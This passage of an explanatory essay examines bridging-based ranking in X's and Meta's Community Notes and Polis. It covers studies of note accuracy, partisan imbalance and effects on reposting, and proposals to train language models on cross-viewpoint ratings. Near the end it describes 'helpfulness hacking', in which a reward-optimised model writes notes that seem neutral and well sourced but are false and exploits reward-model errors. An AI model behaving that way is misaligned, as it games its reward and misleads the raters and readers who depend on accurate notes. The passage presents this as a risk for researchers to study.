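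That difference is small, but X adds a stronger safeguard. *Community Notes by X*, a walkthrough of the algorithm, reports that X refits the model after adding extreme ratings from imaginary raters. Its author believes, but is not certain, that a note must pass on the lower end of the resulting scores. In the example, one imaginary "not helpful" rating from a neutral rater would reduce the score to 0.34 if the note had five real ratings, which is too low to pass, but only to 0.48 if it had fifty.

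The penalties have a larger effect when all the early ratings come from one side. If five raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful, their ratings fit two explanations equally well. The note may be helpful to everyone, with an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of zero, or it may appeal only to their side, with an intercept of zero and a factor of −1.2. The penalties determine how the model divides the approval between the two. The penalty on an intercept is five times that on a factor of the same size, so the model attributes much of the approval to viewpoint. It estimates an intercept of about 0.26 and a factor of about −0.66, and the note fails the tests for both. Even 500 such ratings would raise the intercept only to 0.27, whereas a few favourable ratings from the other side would raise it far more.

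Wojcik and colleagues chose uneven penalties because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one. They also excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had given fewer than ten. After a first round of scoring, they removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time, along with some writers of poorly received notes, and then fitted the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings, so a final score reflects a group selected partly for agreeing with the first result. *Community Notes by X* objects that raters are being asked both to give their honest opinion and to predict the consensus.

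Notes in smaller languages can go unpublished because they receive few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8 per cent of them, compared with 10.9 per cent overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent. The adjustment is imperfect, because notes also gain ratings once X publishes them, but it suggests that the Greek notes were no worse. A developer should therefore treat "needs more ratings" as missing evidence and avoid using such notes as rejected answers. They may be as good as published notes, just as a comment without a Pick may be as good as one with a Pick.

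### Polis and scores based on groups

Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations on digital policy, also learns viewpoints from votes. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Polis then groups people with similar voting patterns and looks for statements with high "group-informed consensus", meaning agreement across the groups. It calculates this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, after a small adjustment for groups with few votes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a simpler alternative, max-min agreement, which ranks a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least.

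The table compares these methods for two equally distant sides, ignoring penalties and Polis's adjustment.

| Approval on the two sides | Note intercept | Rates multiplied | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 100% (note B) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% and 70% (third note) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 85% and 25% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% and 0% (note A) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

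All three methods rank note B first. They differ over contributions that no platform would want to publish. The intercept gives the same score to a note that half of each side likes and to one that one side loves and the other rejects. Only the note factor distinguishes them. The group scores differ clearly between the two notes and, like Stray's standard, rank 50% support from each side above 85% from one and 25% from the other. Under the group scores, a group with no members in favour can effectively veto a statement.

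Sorting people into groups also has a drawback, because someone near a boundary has to be put in one group or another. Wojcik and colleagues preferred a continuous line, partly to avoid the assumptions that sorting requires. The choice may matter less on X, where Andreou and Sirivianos found that active raters form two political camps, than in a community whose members are spread evenly between the extremes.

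Selecting statements with high individual scores also does not guarantee that everyone is represented. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that bridging methods typically lack theoretical guarantees of representation. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) checked whether every sufficiently large group with a shared opinion approved of at least one selected statement. On at least one question, the statements with the most diverse approval failed this test. A selection of statements that offend nobody may leave out the one a minority most wanted others to hear, which a good account of a political dispute would usually include.

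### Judging bridging from the text alone

A classifier can score a comment's text for bridging qualities without any ratings. Perspective, which Park and colleagues tested as a toxicity detector, also scores comments for nuance, compassion, personal stories, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* averaged these seven scores and compared ranking comments by that average with ranking them by diverse approval and by engagement.

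A developer can use such a classifier to score an answer nobody has read. But it measures how a person writes, and opponents may object to what the person says. A respectful, well-reasoned essay for abolishing the death penalty could score highly even though it leaves out the case for keeping it. The classifier might also give a low score to a note that people on both sides of a conflict can accept. Baxter's example is a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current fighting. It contains none of the compassion, curiosity or personal stories that the classifier is trained to detect.

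### Agreement and truth

The model's formula has no term for whether a note is true. Baxter argues that accuracy follows indirectly, because people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This is reasonable for claims on which the two sides have opposite biases. Partisans have good reason to look for errors in a note that embarrasses their own side, so their approval is stronger evidence that the note is accurate than approval from someone on the other side.

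Bridging-based ranking fails for errors that both sides share. If nearly everyone believes a politician said something she never said, both sides may give a high rating to a note that repeats the misquotation. Baxter observes that a note can succeed with weaker writing or a poorer source on topics where people agree, and that notes can be better on divisive topics. So an intercept of 0.5 is better evidence of accuracy on some subjects than on others.

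True statements can also score badly. The interviewer in *The Making of Community Notes* noticed that polarised notes tended to make broad claims, such as that the 2020 election was decided fairly, while successful ones corrected a particular statistic or identified an old photograph. The election claim is correct, but many Republicans would reject it. Corrections score better when they don't challenge a reader's broader beliefs. That may be sensible for a two-sentence note under a post, but a chatbot often has to answer the broader question.

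### Disagreements along a second axis

People who vote the same way can disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. Suppose a note about vaccines cites such an agency, and half of the raters on each political side trust it. All of those who trust it find the note helpful, as do 30 per cent of those who don't. The note is then rated helpful by 65 per cent of raters on both the left and the right, which gives an intercept of 0.25 and a factor of zero. A mediocre note that 65 per cent of every kind of rater found helpful would get the same intercept and factor, so the model cannot show that the vaccine note deeply divided raters according to their trust in the agency.

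Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether divisions like this are common. They fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on a second axis, which they interpreted as trust in institutions. To check that this axis was real, they used a later set of 55.7 million ratings to test how well models with different numbers of axes predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the extra axes did not improve the predictions.

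They also learned raters' positions from other topics, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first on both subjects, so raters seem to carry this disagreement from one topic to another. It is less certain that the disagreement is about trust. The axis they found in this test matched the main model's political axis about as well as it matched the supposed trust axis, and part of the second axis may reflect differences between regions or languages.

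How much a note divides raters on the second axis is strongly linked to whether X publishes it. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of the fifth that divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7 per cent of the fifth that divided them most. Adding a second axis would not by itself have got the most divisive notes published, because their intercepts were low in the two-axis model too, but it would have shown who supported them. X could then require agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

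There are arguments for keeping a single axis. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second one barely improved predictions on their much smaller dataset. Goyal, Arora and Goel point out that most raters have judged fewer than 1 per cent of notes, so extra factors may fit noise and make the intercepts less reliable. They also note that one dimension explains more than 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that party discipline can make legislators look one-dimensional even if they differ on several issues, so Congress may be a poor guide. Their own results largely resolve the concern about noise when predicting ratings, but do not show that a second axis would improve the helpfulness scores. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's team, say that X still uses one factor for practical reasons.

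### When no answer satisfies both sides

If raters who usually disagree cannot find a note they all accept, X shows none. Baxter acknowledges that a note might be justified in such cases, but suspects it would change few minds. His colleague Keith Coleman adds that a correct note that many readers consider unfair could reduce trust in all other notes. They also say that many successful notes concern elections, immigration and abortion, often because a post about a divisive subject contains a simple factual error.

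Notes on those subjects nevertheless succeed much less often. Using keywords to sort notes by topic, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, 7.4 per cent of those about elections, 6.7 per cent of those about immigration and 6.3 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. A collection of successful notes therefore contains relatively few of the arguments that divide people most, and it over-represents the parts of those arguments that a date or a document can settle.

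X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to respond when a user asks whether abortion is wrong, even if it only declines to take a side. Every possible answer might score well below 0.40, the threshold for showing a note on X. The answers could still be ranked, but one could come first because one side liked it a great deal. The threshold keeps X from showing a note like that, but it would no longer apply to a chatbot that had to choose an answer.

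## What field studies of bridging systems found

A developer who trains a model on Community Notes assumes that notes with helpful status are better than notes without it. Researchers cannot test this with the scoring formula, which uses only ratings, so they have checked notes against outside evidence. They have also measured how readers respond and what happens to posts once X displays a note. The checks against outside evidence matter more for training, because a reward model learns which notes the algorithm selects. A displayed note may reduce the sharing of a false post simply because it is a warning, and a worse note might then have worked as well.

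### Are helpful notes accurate?

In a 2024 paper in JAMA, Allen, Desai and colleagues examined a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97.5 per cent of the notes entirely accurate, 2 per cent partly accurate and 0.5 per cent inaccurate, as UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports. With a sample this size, sampling error alone means the true share of entirely accurate notes could be anywhere from about 94 to 99 per cent. Nearly half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7 per cent relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids.

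Many of these notes dealt with easy cases. Desai said that they "typically addressed obvious misinformation", and 37 per cent of them dealt with conspiracy theories. UC San Diego also gives no separate accuracy rate for notes that raters rejected. If those were just as accurate, a helpful rating would not indicate greater accuracy, and the result would show only that people who write notes about vaccines are usually right. The notes are also old, and by June 2026 a single AI writer was producing 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

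*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) checked health notes more strictly and got a less favourable result. It used a language model to test whether each note was relevant and whether its sources supported it. Among notes that raters had found helpful, the model disagreed with the raters on the relevance of 11.7 per cent and the correctness of 14.0 per cent. Two experts then examined 89 notes that raters had found helpful and the model had marked as relevant but incorrect. Some made claims that their sources did not support, some distorted a source or quoted it selectively, and some drew conclusions broader than the evidence.

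The two results are compatible, because a note can make a true claim and cite a page that doesn't support it. Such a note might satisfy a doctor who knows the subject and still fail a check against its sources. A reward model trained on notes like these could favor answers that include a citation, whether or not the citation supports the answer.

*Fact-check?* (2026) provides better evidence that cross-viewpoint approval helps direct notes to false posts. It covers 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok to verify. Contributors had written notes calling the post misleading on 25.4 per cent of the posts Grok judged false and 10.0 per cent of those it judged true. Among posts with such a note, X displayed one on 27.5 per cent of the false posts and 15.5 per cent of the true ones. Multiplying these rates gives displayed notes on 7.0 per cent of all false posts and 1.6 per cent of all true posts.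 The writers' choice of targets made false posts about 2.5 times as likely as true ones to receive a note, and the raters and the algorithm raised the ratio for displayed notes to about 4.5 to one.

Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and a note on a true post is not always a mistake. Of the displayed notes on posts Grok judged true, 37.4 per cent dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details and did not dispute the central claim. The absence of a note is even weaker evidence of whether a post is true. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* describes a rumour about ballot counts in Los Angeles that received no note, although public records plainly refuted it.

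A note's helpful status may be less reliable on the most divisive subjects. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on artificial notes whose helpfulness and slant they had set in advance. When 2,000 honest simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, 7 per cent of the notes that the algorithm published should have failed its own thresholds for helpfulness and slant, though such notes could still be true. That share approached 80 per cent for highly polarised notes in larger simulations, where ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X. A developer collecting notes on contentious politics would be drawing on the kind of debate in which the simulated algorithm made the most errors.

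Some researchers already use helpful status as a measure of truth. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misinformation, takes its true and false labels from helpful notes. The people checking those labels must not use outside knowledge to overrule a note, so if a note is wrong, the benchmark can count a model's correct answer as an error.

### How much notes owe to professional fact-checkers

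Some notes pass on the work of professional fact-checkers, which makes them less valuable as training data than independent judgements would be. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes written by January 2025. At least 5 per cent of the notes linked to a fact-checking organisation. The share was 7 per cent among notes with helpful status and 1 per cent among those rated not helpful.

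Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. The links alone support a weaker claim, since 93 per cent of helpful notes did not link to a fact-check. However, a contributor may learn something from a fact-check and then cite the original document, so counting links probably underestimates how much notes rely on fact-checking.

Notes relied more on fact-checkers when posts were tied to broader narratives or conspiracy theories, and these notes were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. For example, one post presented a lecture by a NASA scientist as a secret war plan, and the note cited a fact-checking site's investigation. By contrast, when someone used an election map as evidence that California had voted Republican in 2020, the contributor needed only a Wikipedia link to show that the map was from 1984.

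In a sample of 20,000 notes with at least 50 ratings each, notes that cited fact-checkers scored higher on average. Raters were more likely to praise their sources, but also more likely to call them missing or unreliable. A developer should therefore not treat notes rated helpful as an independent test of whether fact-checkers are fair. The supply of such notes may also shrink if fact-checkers lose the platform money that funds part of their work.

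### Which party's posts receive notes

If notes corrected one party far more often than the other, a model trained on them might learn to rate that party's claims as less reliable, regardless of their content. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts that person followed. Republicans' posts attracted 60 per cent of the proposed notes and 70 per cent of the helpful ones, or 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts.

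Proposed notes were also rated helpful more often on Republicans' posts (10.4 per cent) than on Democrats' (6.8 per cent). The odds were still 63 per cent higher for Republicans' posts after Renault and colleagues adjusted for the topic and for the user's verification status, followers and activity. Republicans' share of the posts with helpful notes was largest on health (82 per cent) and smallest on the economy (64 per cent).

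Differences in posting volume don't seem to explain the imbalance, because a random sample of 474,394 posts suggested that Democrats still posted more on X than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the company. If most contributors were Democrats looking for Republican mistakes, that could explain the imbalance in proposed notes. But the need for agreement across viewpoints should then have reduced the imbalance among helpful notes, and instead it grew. This argument fits the scoring model, in which adding more raters to one side barely changes a note's intercept.

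However, it does not cover every kind of bias. Suppose Republicans approve 70 per cent of fair notes about their own side, Democrats approve only 50 per cent of fair notes about theirs, and both approve all fair notes about the other side. The average approval is then 85 per cent for notes on Republicans and 75 per cent for notes on Democrats. With the 80 per cent threshold from the earlier example, only the notes on Republicans would pass, even though the notes on both sides were fair. Renault and colleagues do not test for this.

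Contributors' choice of targets could also affect success rates. They proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. Many weak notes on prominent Democrats' posts would lower the success rate for Democrats, but would not explain why Republicans' posts received more helpful notes in total.

The simplest explanation is that Republicans on X shared more misleading claims in this period, and other evidence supports this. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 per cent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 per cent in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share stayed below 1 per cent. Those figures depend on outside ratings of websites, which critics may consider biased. Community Notes provides evidence that is only partly independent, since some notes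 cite fact-checkers.

A developer can keep the corrections without teaching the model to judge by party. It can pair notes that two contributors wrote on the same post when only one reached helpful status. The post and its author are then the same for both notes, much as the position was the same in the paired replies about the minimum wage.

### Meta's notes and the 2026 midterms

Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own Community Notes in 2025. By September 2026, it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and said over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calculates a rate of only 0.036 published notes per contributor. He also points out that fact-check labels covered more than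 49 million items on Meta's platforms in the European Union in 2025.

The comparison between Meta's fact-check labels and X's notes reflects reach more than the amount of judgement involved. Meta's software copies a label to every matching post, whereas X's contributors must write and rate a note for each post separately. The copied labels would add little to a training set. Fifty thousand notes is a useful amount of training data, although X had published more than twice as many by January 2025.

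The larger obstacle is access to data. Meta's public dashboard links to only about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours, and the company does not release the ratings or the rejected notes. An outside developer therefore cannot make preference pairs or check whether raters on both sides approved of a note.

For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 helpful notes from the month before the November midterms, using a fuller data feed he found behind the dashboard. A language model classified 1,669 of them as about American politics, and he agreed with 90 per cent of its classifications in a sample he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

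This is one journalist's assessment, but it concerns the label itself. Raters with different politics may approve a note because it is harmless or agreeably worded, even if it corrects nothing. A model trained on such notes could learn to add unnecessary background, which would do little to improve a chatbot that people already find evasive.

### Do readers trust notes?

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. For the others, each misleading post came with a brief flag from expert fact-checkers, a brief flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note that explained the problem. Participants rated their trust in each fact-check on a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1.

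Trust averaged 0.63 for notes, 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for community flags. After statistical adjustment, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.8 percentage points, while replacing it with a community flag lowered trust by 1.3 points. Readers evidently valued the notes' explanations more than the involvement of ordinary users. Notes also did the most to help readers recognise misleading posts, raising perceived misleadingness by 9.6 points, compared with 7.1 for expert flags and 6.0 for community flags.

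These results cannot show that bridging selects more trustworthy notes, because every note in the experiment had already reached helpful status and there were no rejected notes for comparison. The experiment also did not include explanations written by experts, which might have earned as much trust as the notes or more. The practical lesson for a chatbot is that a correction should give its reasons, and a developer could teach that without any community record.

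The experiment provides some evidence about partisan bias in notes. When a misleading post suited their own side, Biden supporters trusted a note 6.4 points more than an expert flag, while Trump supporters trusted it only 2.3 points more. If raters on X behave similarly, notes that correct Republicans should face more resistance from the poster's own side than notes that correct Democrats. Unequal resistance is therefore less likely to explain why Republicans' posts have more helpful notes.

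### What a displayed note does to a post

A displayed note clearly reduces sharing, but researchers had to separate its effect from the natural decline in every post's popularity. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a helpful note. For each post with a helpful note, they made a "synthetic control", a mixture of posts without a displayed note, weighted so that its views, replies, likes and reposts nearly matched those of the noted post until the note appeared. They used the mixture's later engagement to estimate what would have happened without the note. As a test, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and correctly found no effect during that hour.

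Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a method called difference-in-differences on a collection of 237,180 posts. They matched each post that received a displayed note with a similar one that did not, and compared how the two changed. Suppose reposts fall from 100 to 40 an hour on posts with a note and from 100 to 80 on the matched posts. The estimated effect is:

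(40/100) / (80/100) − 1 = −0.5, or 50 per cent fewer reposts

The table gives these two estimates and a third, from *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024).

| Study | Fall in reposts after the note appeared | Fall in the post's total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | almost half | 16.3–20.8% |

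An earlier version of Chuai and colleagues' paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), put the fall in spread after a note was displayed at 62.0 per cent. Much of the difference from Slaughter and colleagues' figure is probably due to timing, because notes became more effective as the programme matured and the larger study continued until June 2024. X's own randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, found that notes made individual users 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost misleading posts.

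Delay explains why the totals are so much smaller. If a post will receive 1,000 reposts and the note appears after 750, it can affect only the last 250. Preventing 46 per cent of those would reduce the total by 115, or 11.5 per cent, almost exactly Slaughter and colleagues' result. In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes typically appeared 18 hours after the post, but half of the reposts that posts with notes received in their first 36 hours came within about six hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have prevented 52 per cent of reposts. In Slaughter and colleagues' study, notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced total reposts by 24.9 per cent, and those that took more than 47 hours had almost no effect.

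Some of this delay comes from bridging itself, since the algorithm has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, argues in *The trust consensus paradox* that the features that make notes credible also limit them on polarising subjects. Many notes never appear, and in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) attribute this to the design. Delay matters much less for training, because a note that took three days to reach helpful status is as useful an example as one that took three hours.

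Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of a user deleting a post were 94 per cent higher if its note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for display than if it scored just below. Notes just above and just below the threshold are nearly equal in quality, so the difference must come from displaying them. They also found that, among displayed notes, those with higher scores reduced reposting more. This is some evidence that the score measures something useful, although high scores may also go to notes on obvious errors, which readers would be quicker to stop sharing.

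Displayed notes reduced reposts by 62.5 per cent among left-leaning users and 62.6 per cent among right-leaning ones. But Chuai and colleagues found a smaller effect on political posts than on others. In the earlier version of their paper, the reductions were 57.8 per cent for political posts and 63.6 per cent for others. None of these studies compared bridging with another way of choosing notes, so they cannot show that agreement across viewpoints caused left- and right-leaning users to respond similarly.

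### Experiments with whole feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) showed in an experiment that changing a feed's ranking can affect how people feel about their political opponents. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week.

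Participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with unchanged feeds. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, although the uncertainty is wide, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect.

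The experiment did not test bridging, because the model selected posts for their hostility and nobody asked whether Democrats and Republicans both approved of the posts that remained. The results support removing contempt from political text, which a developer could do with a moderation record or a classifier, but they are little help in judging which of two civil answers is fairer.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing bridging, over a longer period. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One alternative promoted posts that Perspective, the text classifier described earlier, scored highly for traits such as compassion and reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted toxic posts. A third added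 news from credible outlets. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. In recent decades it has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences overall. The effects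 might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people chose to post.

Only two alternatives significantly reduced polarisation on their own, one that added news and one that both promoted posts with bridging traits and demoted toxic posts. The alternative closest to Community Notes used a language model to guess which posts average Republicans and Democrats would both value, and it did not significantly reduce polarisation on its own. This is weak evidence against bridging, because only 1,433 people received this version and technical problems delayed its start. The experiment also did not test whether approval from real opponents would have selected better posts.

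## Training a language model on bridging ratings

Ratings from people who usually disagree could teach a language model which texts both sides accept. The model can also write new texts, while a feed or a notes system can only choose among existing ones. The earliest attempts predicted how individual people would judge a draft, then combined the predictions into one score.

### Predicting each person's approval

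In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) put UK participants into groups of four or five and asked them for short written opinions on questions such as whether to tax sugary drinks. A language model used the opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then used each participant's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each draft, and the system showed the group the draft with the best combined score.

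Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one gives the same draft different scores for different people, so it can represent a dispute. The developer then has to decide how to combine the scores. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and α sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality between them. With α = 0, W is the plain average. As α grows, W approaches the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose one draft would get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 from three people, and another would get 0.65 from each. The first draft scores higher with α = 0 (0.70 to 0.65), but the second scores higher with α = 2 (0.65 to 0.54).

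In practice, the choice of formula did not reliably change the group's average agreement or the strongest dissenter's agreement. The drafts already aimed at consensus, so perhaps few of them pleased most of a group but displeased one member. A chatbot's ordinary answers could vary more in how evenly they please a group.

More than 70 per cent of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of models that were only prompted. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning, in which Bakker and colleagues trained the language model on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. In a regression of participants' agreement, fine-tuning had a coefficient of 0.40, and choosing among drafts by predicted approval added 0.12.

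In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the system into the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. It converts each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts, then combines the rankings in a simulated election. Rankings don't record how strongly a person feels, so nobody gains by exaggerating their preferences. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

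In 75 groups, one member was trained to act as a mediator and promised a bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Critiques also increased the weight of minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

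*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to the groups' endorsement. This conflicts with the small effect of ranking in the 2022 experiment. The value of predicted approval probably depends on how good and how varied the initial drafts are.

Both projects paid their participants, most of whom came from online work platforms. A developer can therefore combine ratings across viewpoints without any community record. Community ratings are worth the trouble of using only if they offer something else, such as greater numbers, more knowledge or more care.

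### Supernotes

X publishes how each Community Notes rater judged each note. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used 2.1 million of these ratings to choose among notes written by a language model. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that combined information from existing notes. A neural network then predicted how a particular rater would judge a draft. Its inputs were the text of the post and the draft, and two numbers for the rater (the rater factor and the rater's leniency).

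De and colleagues drew a random jury of raters, predicted a rating from each, and used the Community Notes algorithm to turn the ratings into a score, the note intercept. They drew each rating at random according to its predicted probability, so if every juror had a 60 per cent chance of choosing "helpful", about 60 per cent of the jury would choose it. Using each juror's most likely rating would have made that jury unanimous and inflated the score. On older posts with several notes, the simulated juries picked the note with the highest real score 70 per cent of the time, about twice as often as guessing would.

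Forty-two Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, then compared the winning drafts with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They chose the winning draft 75.2 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people compared the winning drafts with random drafts by the same language model on 40 posts, and chose the winning draft 61.5 per cent of the time. The follow-up is better evidence of what the ratings contributed, because the same model wrote both texts.

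The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much each step contributes. If both results hold for the same posts and people, a random draft would beat the best existing note about 65 per cent of the time. More than half of the advantage would then come from having a language model combine the notes, and the rest from using predicted ratings to choose the draft.

The scores also show a risk of relying on predictions. De and colleagues used only posts for which the simulated jury gave the new draft more than 0.40, X's threshold for showing a note. When they calculated scores from participants' actual ratings, the new drafts averaged 0.32 and existing notes averaged 0.24. Each draft had only about five ratings, and paid participants may rate notes more harshly than X's volunteers, which could explain some of the shortfall. But picking the highest of 100 predictions also favours drafts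 that the network happens to overrate. Reinforcement learning would optimise much more strongly for high predictions, so it would exploit more of the network's mistakes.

### The proposal for reinforcement learning

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the language model itself, using a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note, and the system would calculate the note's expected intercept from those predictions and use it as the reward. Supernotes used the intercept to pick a draft but did not train the model that wrote it.

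Suppose a post claims that crime has doubled under a city's new mayor. Draft A reads, "Recorded crime fell by 4 per cent, and the people spreading this know it." Draft B reads, "Police figures show that recorded crime fell by 4 per cent in the mayor's first year." Both link to the figures. The reward model predicts that the mayor's supporters will give draft A an average rating of 0.95 and opponents will give it 0.45, and that each group will give draft B an average of 0.85.

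If nine in ten raters supported the mayor, draft A would average 0.90 and draft B 0.85. Under the simplified intercept formula used earlier, with two equally distant sides, draft A scores 0.30 and draft B 0.45, so training would favour draft B. Because the gap is small, a model that had written the two drafts equally often would write draft B only 54 per cent of the time with β = 1, compared with 82 per cent with β = 10. A developer would need a large β for the training to have much effect, but a large β also magnifies any error in the predicted ratings.

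If draft C were the same as draft B except that it gave the fall as 14 per cent, a network like the one in Supernotes would probably give the two drafts nearly the same score, because it reads the note's text but does not open its links. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. Human raters can follow a link, but fewer of them will do so as false notes become more convincing.

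Li and colleagues also warn that a model that only maximises the predicted intercept would quickly settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach the subject from another angle. That might preserve some variety, but it would not improve accuracy, since a false note can be original too. For accuracy, they suggest giving human raters an AI critic that checks a note's sources and an AI defender that responds to the critic. They also insist that only people should decide which notes to show. A chatbot's answers have no such check, because users see them as soon as the model writes them.

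The proposal did not include a training experiment, but *CommunityNotes* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well a reward model might do. The researchers trained models on notes from 104,966 posts to predict whether raters had found each note helpful, and for what reasons. The best model for English notes had an F1 score of 0.92 on helpfulness, but no model reached 0.70 on the reasons. A reward model could therefore correctly predict that raters will find a note helpful but be wrong about whether the reason will be its sources or its tone.

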